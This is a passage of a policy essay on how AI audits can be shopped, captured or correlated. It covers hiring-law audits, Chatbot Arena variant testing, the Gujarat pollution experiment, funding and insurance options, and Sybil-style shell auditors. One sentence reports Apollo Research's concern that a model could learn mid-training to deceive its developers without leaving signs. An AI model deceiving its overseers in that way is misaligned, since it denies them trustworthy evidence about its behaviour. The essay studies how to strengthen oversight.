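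The law sets no pass mark. Under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But a poor ratio can still be expensive. In December 2025, New York State expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent, so a published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant's case.

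An employer that dislikes its audit result can commission another audit and publish that one, because the law requires it to publish only the most recent. It can also change what the auditor measures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. If recruiters correct some of the tool's bias in later interviews, auditing the whole process will produce a better ratio than auditing the tool alone.

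The easiest option for an employer is to publish nothing. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and reports that they published 19 audits in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice the law requires. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no posted audit might not use a tool the law covers.

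In December 2025, the state comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency also struggled to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits, according to a press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. Among 32 companies, the agency had found one potential violation and the comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

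None of this proves that employers have bought several audits and published the best. The law simply gives outsiders no way to find out.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Better evidence of selective testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. Visitors enter a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

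*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten over three months. The developers could see each variant's score and did not have to publish scores they disliked. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to Chatbot Arena about how often it showed Cohere's model to visitors.

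To see what a developer could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also ran simulations but reported the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

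LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error. It estimated that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It added that every developer may test several variants and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

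The criticism holds despite the margin of error, because a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from that error. But the operator is right that more votes reduce the gain. The margins in the Cohere experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes, both the error and the gain would be roughly half as large. Publishing only the best score does inflate it, but probably by much less than 100 points.

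Choosing the best of several different variants is also less harmful than choosing the luckiest audit, as long as the developer releases the variant it chose. With Llama 4, Meta released a different version to the public from the one that ranked highly, which it had customised to please voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator wrote that Meta should have made this clearer.

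The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants an unreleased model ranked must confirm in writing that it will release that same model. Scores from private tests remain preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. Once a test of a public model begins, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score. But developers may still test several unreleased variants and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish all scores and limit developers to about three variants at a time.

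### Remedies and their costs

A public register of audits would supply the information that Clarkson said the bond market lacked. The developer and the auditor would record their names, the version of the system and the audit standard before the auditor sees any evidence. Since 2005, leading medical journals have similarly refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients.

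The register would help readers even if the failed reports stayed secret. The table uses the same 1,000 systems and assumes that each developer stops seeking audits once it passes one.

| First pass | Sound systems | Unsound systems | Confidence after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first audit | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| On the second audit | 38 | 32 | 54% |
| On the third audit | 2 | 26 | 7% |

A single earlier failure removes most of a certificate's value, unless the developer repaired the system between the two audits. The register would have to record such repairs, or readers would discount the new certificate even though the developer had fixed the fault. Registration could also reveal an unreleased product to competitors, but a regulator could keep the entry confidential until release.

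Informal contact is a harder problem because an auditor can hint at its likely conclusion before anyone registers anything. Bolton and colleagues think a regulator may have to audit the agencies to catch this. Developers also have good reasons to commission private tests early, while they can still fix what the tests find. A scheme could permit these tests if the firm running them doesn't certify the system and the final auditor sees the results.

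Publishing every result goes further. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, the market works as well as the credit rating agencies' information allows if issuers pay before they see the rating and every rating becomes public. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main agencies required only payment in advance, so issuers could still shop for the best rating. The drawbacks in the model are that issuers would buy fewer ratings and that an agency that had already been paid would have less reason to work hard, so somebody would have to check its methods.

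A developer that must publish failed audits may choose not to request a voluntary one. Audits under California's SB 813 are voluntary, so a publication rule there could leave independent verification organizations (IVOs) with few clients. The rule suits compulsory audits better, provided that it also covers unfinished ones. In Illinois, the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report, so a developer that dismisses its auditor before then may have nothing to publish.

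Requiring developers to explain a change of auditor would help close that gap, and it costs little. American listed companies already have to report a change of accountant within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The former accountant states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's description. An AI auditor would need the same right to reply, even if it had signed a confidentiality agreement. The developer and auditor could still agree on a bland explanation, and the rule wouldn't cover a developer that rejects several auditors before it first hires one.

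A developer can also shop within a single audit if its scope isn't settled before the results arrive. Suppose the auditor runs five tests, an unsound system has an independent 20% chance of passing each, and the developer can choose afterwards which one counts. The system again has a 67% chance of passing. To prevent this, the developer and auditor should fix the system version, the tests and the pass mark before testing begins. Otherwise they can decide after seeing the results whether the pass mark is 80% or 81%, an example given by Faveri and colleagues.

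A fixed scope could prevent an auditor from following up an unexpected danger, so the auditor must be free to add tests, as long as the report labels them as additions. Developers could also train a model to pass tests they know about. The auditor can reduce that risk by announcing what it will measure but keeping the questions secret.

Assigning auditors at random would prevent developers from choosing their own, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the auditors' methods. The other remedies let developers choose but make their choice visible.

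A buyer can get part of this protection without a new law. It can require the vendor to list in the contract every outside audit of the system that the vendor has commissioned in the past two years, including those it ended early. A vendor that left out a failed audit would then be in breach, though the buyer would still have to discover the omission.

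## Choosing who assigns and pays the auditor

A developer that must disclose its failed audits can still choose its auditor. A regulator can go further and stop the developer from choosing the auditor, paying it, or both. The developer gains from a lenient audit under every arrangement, because it gets its certificate sooner and has less to repair, but the arrangements differ mainly in who else gains.

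| Arrangement | Who else gains from leniency | Who bears the cost | Where the expertise comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | The auditor, which wants to be rehired | Developer | Firms the developer knows |
| Public body assigns, developer pays | An auditor that wants other work or jobs from the developer | Developer, plus the cost of running the assignment | The same firms |
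| Public body assigns, common fund pays | The same, and the fund's managers if the industry appoints them | All developers, through a levy | The same firms, and new ones the fund supports |
| Government audits | Officials who want a national champion to succeed | Taxpayers or a levy | Staff the government must recruit |
| Insurer commissions the audit | Nobody, as long as the insurer would pay for the harm | Developer, through its premium | The insurer's engineers and outside firms |

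The first arrangement is the usual one, and it doesn't require a new agency to find auditors when there are few of them. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the California Assembly committee quotes.

Fathom rates OpenAI's policy proposal as weaker than Anthropic's framework and the federal discussion draft because OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditor without requiring a government licence. But developers would also choose their own auditor under the FRONTIER Act's licensing system.

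### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports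 could lose its certification.

Nobody trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

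The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, giving more plants to audit firms with more teams.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
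- They sent staff from engineering colleges to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

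Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney gases, auditors had reported 7% of plants over the limit, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, while the re-checks found 19% there.

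The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still placed 39% of the treated plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. The 15 audit firms that worked under both systems in the second year reported more violations at the treated plants than at the others. The false reports were therefore mostly due to incentives, as the same firms could measure pollution properly when they had a financial reason to.

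About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

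The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

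Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. A legislature that adopts only random assignment therefore can't expect an 80% fall in false reports.

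The parts probably depend on one another. If a central pool pays a flat fee but plants still choose their auditors, they will choose lenient ones. If plants choose and someone re-checks the results, auditors known for leniency still attract clients. If auditors are only paid more, they can keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the client, without taking any more measurements.

There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the surprise re-checks. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else that changed that January could explain the jump. At plants under the usual system, auditors also seemed to become more accurate after a surprise re-check there. The experiment has no comparable evidence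 for random assignment, which proposals for AI auditing tend to emphasise.

Under the usual system, Gujarat made plants change auditors after three years, but auditors still misreported 29% of readings. Rotation does little to prevent misreporting if the client picks the next auditor, because every auditor then competes for clients by being lenient.

Duflo and colleagues followed the system for only two years. They note that auditors might eventually collude with the people who re-check them.

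### What differs for AI developers

In the first year of the experiment, 18 audit firms completed 163 audits of treated plants, or about nine each, and every audit contained many readings. This gave the researchers enough data to rank the auditors. An auditor of frontier models might complete only one or two audits a year, so a score based on them would mostly reflect luck.

Accuracy is also harder to define in AI audits. Two people who sample the same pipe by the same method should get similar numbers, but two competent auditors could reach different verdicts under the FRONTIER Act's open-ended test, and no instrument can settle which is right. A bonus for matching the re-check would reward an auditor for guessing what the second auditor will think. The bonus would work better for narrow claims, such as whether a safeguard blocks the share of harmful requests the developer reports.

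Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and in the year before the study it disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants. An accurate AI audit may change much less if no authority acts on it. Assigning auditors also does nothing about companies that stay out of the system. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, some because they disputed that the rule covered them.

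Hiring software is much more like the factories than frontier models are. It has many vendors, and two auditors with the same data should calculate the same impact ratio under New York City's law. A city could assign auditors to these vendors, set a fee and re-check a sample using existing methods.

### Letting a public body assign the auditor

Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The rule could remove most of the pressure that audit fees put on the auditor, even though the developer still pays them. In the earlier calculation, an auditor stood to lose *q* × *n* × *f* by reporting a failure, where *q* was the increase in its chance of losing the client. If a public body assigns the next audit regardless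 of the result, *q* is zero for audit fees.

An auditor assigned to a developer can still lose any other business it does with that developer. Suppose it also earns $10 million a year from consulting for the developer, as in the earlier example. At a 5% chance of detection, assignment lowers the penalty needed to keep the auditor honest only from $720 million to $600 million. An assignment rule therefore also needs to ban other business between the two during the audit and for some time afterward.

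The agency could assign auditors by lottery. It would list the approved auditors with the skills for the particular audit, remove any with a conflict of interest, and draw one of the rest, giving firms with more available teams a higher chance. The agency would also have to control admission to the list, because an audit firm's owner could otherwise enter several shell firms to improve its odds.

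Developers should be able to object to an auditor that has a conflict of interest or poor security. If they could object without giving reasons, they could steer the draw towards a lenient auditor. Suppose five auditors are eligible and one is lenient. A random draw gives the developer a 20% chance of getting the lenient one. If the developer can strike out two names beforehand, the chance rises to 33%. If it can reject two auditors after seeing who has been drawn, the chance is 60%, because it gets up to three draws from the five. The agency should therefore decide each objection and publish the reason.

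Because so few firms are qualified, the draw may sometimes include only one or two. The agency could then split the audit, with one firm testing for biological risks and another examining the developer's security. It could also admit foreign auditors. Even if only one qualified firm exists, assignment stops the developer from dismissing it.

The length of the assignment also matters, because an auditor has to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models before it can spot what is missing. Length will matter more if auditors start to inspect training itself, as Apollo Research proposed in July 2026. According to MINT Research, Apollo is concerned that a model might learn to deceive its developers partway through training and show no sign of it in the finished version. Apollo's proposed reviews would cover intermediate versions, training data and how the developer responded to warning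 signs.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. If the learning costs $1 million once and each yearly audit costs $2 million, using a new auditor every year costs $3 million a year. A three-year term lowers the average to about $2.3 million a year and a five-year term to $2.2 million, so three years is enough to get most of the saving. The term should be fixed and followed by a gap, so that neither side can offer an early renewal.

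A developer will also be more reluctant to show its secrets to an auditor it did not choose. In 2026, AVERI, Google DeepMind and other partners tested a partial solution. They ran a small Gemini model on AVERI's confidential test questions inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The protection added less than 5% to the computing cost, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's services helped verify that the environment was secure. The method can help an assigned auditor run tests, but not interview staff or read internal messages.

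### Paying from a common fund

A common fund would remove the remaining financial link between auditor and developer. Anthropic (2026) recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer, and mentions a common industry fund as one possibility. It says government agencies could also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign the highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Its basic requirement, however, is only that each developer engage a qualified evaluator. The framework doesn't set the size of a levy or say who would run the fund.

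Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, has also proposed pooled funding. An earlier version of the proposal, which Tech Policy Press published in 2025, called for frontier companies to pay into an "AI Assessment Fund". Brundage has raised the idea too. AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind.

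None of these proposals includes the arithmetic. As a rough example, suppose six developers each need a $2 million audit every year, or $12 million in total. The fund also needs perhaps $3 million for re-checks and another $3 million to run the draw and help new auditors start up. If the six together spend $120 billion a year on AI development, a levy of 0.015% of that spending raises the required $18 million. A developer that spends $60 billion pays $9 million, and one that spends $1 billion pays $150,000.

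The smaller developer pays far less than its audit costs. This subsidy is reasonable because a small company can build a dangerous model, and the public benefits from knowing whether it has. A levy on spending, unlike one on sales, also covers a company that has spent billions but has no revenue yet.

In this example, one company provides half the money. If contributions are voluntary, it can threaten to leave after a harsh report, and the fund has the same problem as an auditor with one big client. The law should therefore fix the formula and make payment compulsory, and the fund should hold at least a year's costs in reserve. Since the Enron scandal, listed companies in the United States have paid a similar compulsory fee, based mainly on their market value, to support the body that inspects their auditors, although they still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

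The fund would set the fee and scope before the draw and pay the same amount whether the system passes or fails. It would also have to pay an auditor that can't finish because the developer withheld evidence. Otherwise a developer could punish an auditor financially by refusing to cooperate. If the fee were too low, auditors would cut corners to avoid a loss, as in Gujarat, so the fund should check its fees against the hours auditors actually work.

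Paying auditors from a pooled fund can make them depend on the industry instead of on one developer. If developers appoint the fund's board, auditors may avoid findings that would embarrass all developers, such as a weakness in a safety method that every company uses. Developers could advise on technical matters, but representatives of people at risk from AI should control the budget.

### Government as the auditor

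A government could also employ the auditors itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine settings, including aircraft safety, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, the claims were hard to verify and the information was sensitive.

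They proposed a similar division of work for AI. Public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could review a company's governance and security, and run tests that only require prompting a model. The researchers also distinguished between gathering evidence and judging it, as in nuclear cybersecurity, where the operator's own staff help gather the evidence but public bodies judge it.

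A public body has no fees to lose, but it needs skilled people. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. At $250,000 each, 200 people would cost $50 million a year, which is small compared with what developers spend. Recruiting them is likely to be harder than funding them, since even METR struggles to compete with AI companies' pay.

Their comparison shows how governments divide the work but does not measure whether the division makes anyone safer. They assumed that an arrangement is effective when it suits the risks of its industry. The Gujarat study provides much stronger evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report, but it covered only private auditors of pollution.

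American legislation has since moved towards private auditors. The FRONTIER Act would leave a private IVO to judge even whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. The EU is closer to the 2024 proposal in a few areas. For example, a public authority will assess biometric systems for the police.

Public testing has grown alongside these laws. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the sealed environment for a second evaluation of Gemini in 2026, with its own confidential questions. But a public auditor needs a legal right to examine a model, and even that right may not help if another country blocks access, as the United States did to Britain's AI Security Institute.

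Anthropic thinks a government evaluator could eventually supplement or replace private ones. For now, a small team of government experts would probably be more useful judging the evidence and re-checking private audits than conducting every audit itself. The team could also take over if a private auditor failed.

### Letting insurers commission the audit

An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance. This would give insurers a reason to demand strict audits, because they would have to pay for harm that a lenient audit missed.

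Trout (2026) makes a fuller case in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for an AI insurance start-up, though he completed the research before joining it. He points out that insurers have often financed safety work because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. American car insurers, for example, paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Insurers can also judge rare disasters fairly well when they knowingly cover them. Nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000.

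Investors also have money at risk, and Brundage told Fortune (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026) that they might demand audits before putting large sums into AI companies. But investors have less reason to be cautious than insurers, because they profit if a risky product succeeds and can lose no more than they put in, while an insurer gets only its premium.

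An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and a $10 million audit would halve that chance. The audit would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year. But if the policy pays out at most $500 million, the audit would save the insurer only an expected $2.5 million, so the insurer won't commission it. The limit would have to exceed $2 billion before the audit saved the insurer more than it cost.

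The same reasoning works well for smaller harms. If a vendor of hiring software has a 10% chance of losing a $20 million discrimination case, and a $300,000 audit would halve that chance, the audit saves the insurer an expected $1 million.

Insurers can also stop offering cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or limited their cover, and the US government had to step in. Some are already retreating from AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re do offer AI cover through Google Cloud, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such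 arrangements as exceptions.

If the law required insurance that nobody sold, the largest developers could insure themselves through subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. They would then be choosing their own auditors again, through companies they own. Smaller developers might have to close.

Some critics doubt that insurers would reduce harm even where they stay. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, base their scepticism on the record of cyber insurance. Trout accepts part of the criticism. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, because written findings could be used as evidence of negligence. An insurer wants to avoid claims, and hiding a fault can be cheaper than repairing it. The Institute for Law and AI also points out that insurance stops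 tracking risk if the law doesn't hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

Trout's preferred remedy is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that making frontier companies share liability for one another's catastrophes could lead them to form a mutual, and notes that large American law firms already have them. But a mutual with half a dozen members can't spread a very large loss far. If six members shared the loss equally, a $100 billion catastrophe would cost each almost $17 billion. The members might also agree on undemanding standards that suit all of them, as could happen with a pooled fund under industry control.

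AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes selling catastrophe bonds as another way to raise more capital. Investors would earn a high return but lose money if a specified disaster happened. The bonds could increase insurance cover, but an investor with a small share of a bond has little reason to inspect the developer and would have to rely on somebody else's audit.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that ordinary insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. For hiring software and similar products, an insurer could make cover conditional on an audit by a firm it chooses. For frontier models, it would do better to base its premium on the report of an auditor that a public body has assigned. A developer that received a bad report would then pay more for insurance,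 even if the regulator took no action.

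## Recognising several auditing bodies under one control

An agency that assigns auditors by lottery has to know how many separate auditors are on its list. If one investor secretly owns four of the ten firms on the list, there are only seven separate parties, and the investor wins 40% of the draws when it should win about 14%. The investor might also own both the firm that does an audit and the firm that later re-checks it.

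### Douceur's result

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, described this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central operator. Designers guard against faulty and hostile machines by duplication, for example by keeping copies of a file on several machines. This works only if the machines are separate, but participants see only each other's messages, and one machine can send messages under many names.

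Douceur asked whether participants in a network could work out for themselves which names belonged to separate machines. They could give every name a calculation that fully occupies an ordinary computer and demand a quick answer. He proved that a machine with ten times the power of the weakest one the network must admit can still pass as ten machines. He also proved that if the tests don't all happen at the same moment, a single ordinary machine can take them one after another and collect any number of names. Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with enough accepted names can vouch for as many more as it likes.

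"The Sybil Attack" (Douceur, 2002) concludes that without a trusted central authority, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. An authority can help prevent this by checking information that never appears in the participants' messages. For example, it can ask for a passport and refuse to certify the same person twice.

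An authority that registers identities prevents Sybil attacks only if it checks who is behind each one. The identities on a state register of AI auditors are companies, and the office that registers companies confirms that each one legally exists, not that a different person controls it. Anyone can lawfully set up five companies in an afternoon, usually for a few hundred dollars each. All five could then register as auditors under California's AB 1405, which doesn't require auditors to name their owners.

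The weaknesses Douceur found also have close parallels in auditing. If an agency inspects applicants one at a time, the same six experts can appear on the staff lists of five firms. If it asks all five firms to demonstrate their work in the same week, their owner needs five teams, though a rich owner could hire them. If admission requires only two references from existing auditors, an owner with two firms on the register can supply the references for a third.

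### Shells, prepared reports and shared tools

The simplest form of common control is the shell company. It has a name, an address and perhaps a licence, but no independent staff, and its owner decides what it reports.

Separately owned firms can also sign work that one party has prepared. A consultant or software vendor writes the tests, findings and conclusions, and each firm adds its signature. Checking who owns the firms won't reveal this, because the owners may never have met. Each firm's link to the vendor might be a contract, or just a steady supply of clients.

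Firms that do their own work may still share staff, tools or AI models. A freelance specialist in biological risk might work for three evaluators, and if she overlooks a way to make a pathogen, all three reports will omit it. Two firms that use the same AI model to read a developer's documents will tend to miss the same passages. No one is directing the firms in these cases, and they may be honest, but a reader who counts their reports as separate opinions will be overconfident.

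| Arrangement | What one party supplies | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | The decision | Ownership records, directors, start-up money |
| Signing prepared work | The findings and conclusions | Drafts, file histories, wording repeated across clients |
| Shared staff, tools or AI models | Part of the examination | Staff lists, lists of tools, mistakes in common |

All three arrangements weaken a rule that requires several approvals. Take a buyer that demands passes from three auditors, each of which mistakenly passes 20% of unsound systems. If the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three pass an unsound system is

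0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If one owner controls all three bodies, the chance that an unsound system passes all three can be as high as 20%, because one examination may decide every result. That is 25 times the chance with independent bodies, assuming the owner is honest. An owner as compliant as the captured auditor in the earlier example would pass 90% of unsound systems under all three names.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

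Auditors who share staff and tools usually fall somewhere between these extremes. The earlier formula for correlated mistakes, derived by comparing variances, gives the number of independent opinions they are equivalent to.

If *n* auditors each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share of them that miss it has a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*

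For *m* independent auditors, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With nine auditors and a correlation of 0.44, this is 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two. Adding auditors could never raise it above 1 ÷ *ρ*, or about 2.3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred the figure of 0.44 from a study in which nine AI models were worth "roughly two" independent votes. That study, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 votes.

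Kohli used nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one pair on average.

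The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the models had been independent. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a later study, tested ten open-weight models and found that together they were worth 3.51 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors. Two auditors therefore can't assume their results are independent just because one uses Claude and the other uses Gemini.

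These studies measured models judging short texts, not firms auditing developers, so the exact correlations may not carry over. Human auditors may well overlap less. On Kohli's main set of questions, the effective number for the human annotators was 5.8. But people who work separately also make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists explained this by noting that some inputs are hard for everyone.

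The effective number also doesn't fully determine how often a whole panel fails. Applying Kohli's correlation of 0.39 to the three auditors above, the chance that all of them pass an unsound system ranges from about 9%, if there are some faults that no auditor can detect, to about 7%, if faults vary more smoothly in difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare both possibilities and note that data on pairs of reviewers can't distinguish them. Either way, the risk is about ten times the 0.8% that a buyer would calculate by assuming independence.

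### Grading an audit by its weakest property

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed giving every audit three grades, each from 0 to 3. The grade for control uses the four levels of independence described earlier. The other two grades cover the technology the auditor shares with the system it audits and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

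| Grade | Control | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reviews itself | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different version of the model, some shared tools | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | Separate firm that the developer pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes |
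| 3 | Auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with rights of access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records made in a sealed computing environment |

If a regulator appoints and pays an auditor, but the auditor runs the developer's own model on the developer's own account of events, the audit scores 3 for control but 0 overall. This is because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will sign any conclusion, an auditor using the developer's model will miss what that model misses, and false records can support any story.

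The researchers applied their model to an AI agent that checks invoices. They calculated that an outside firm using the agent's own model family would find and report only 8.9% of the faults the agent had missed, in the category of fault the firm handled worst. An internal team with unrelated technology and secure records would report 51.6%. These figures depend on values the researchers assumed, such as the internal team reporting 60% of the faults it finds, so they are not detection rates for real audits. The internal team still does better under a less favourable assumption about the best technology, which lowers its figure to 30.6%.

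Taking the lowest grade discards useful information. The internal team in this example and a regulator's auditor that has unrelated technology but relies on the provider's logs both get an overall grade of 1. In the researchers' model, that auditor finds no faults in two of the four categories. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Averaging them would be worse than taking the lowest, because a high grade for control would hide worthless evidence.

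The grades describe an auditor's independence from the company it audits, but the same questions can help someone judge whether two auditors are independent of each other. Two firms with different owners and AI models may both have relied on the same logs from the developer. If those logs are false, both firms will be wrong.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also cap an auditor's technology score at 1 if the auditor won't reveal which technology it uses. A regulator could similarly count firms with undisclosed owners as one firm until they show otherwise.

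### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, a start-up called Delve was accused of writing reports that separate audit firms then signed. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. The reports concern data security, not AI safety, though Delve's clients include AI companies.

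The allegations come from DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of anonymous former customers who compared notes. Their main evidence is a spreadsheet that Delve had left public, which linked to hundreds of draft reports.

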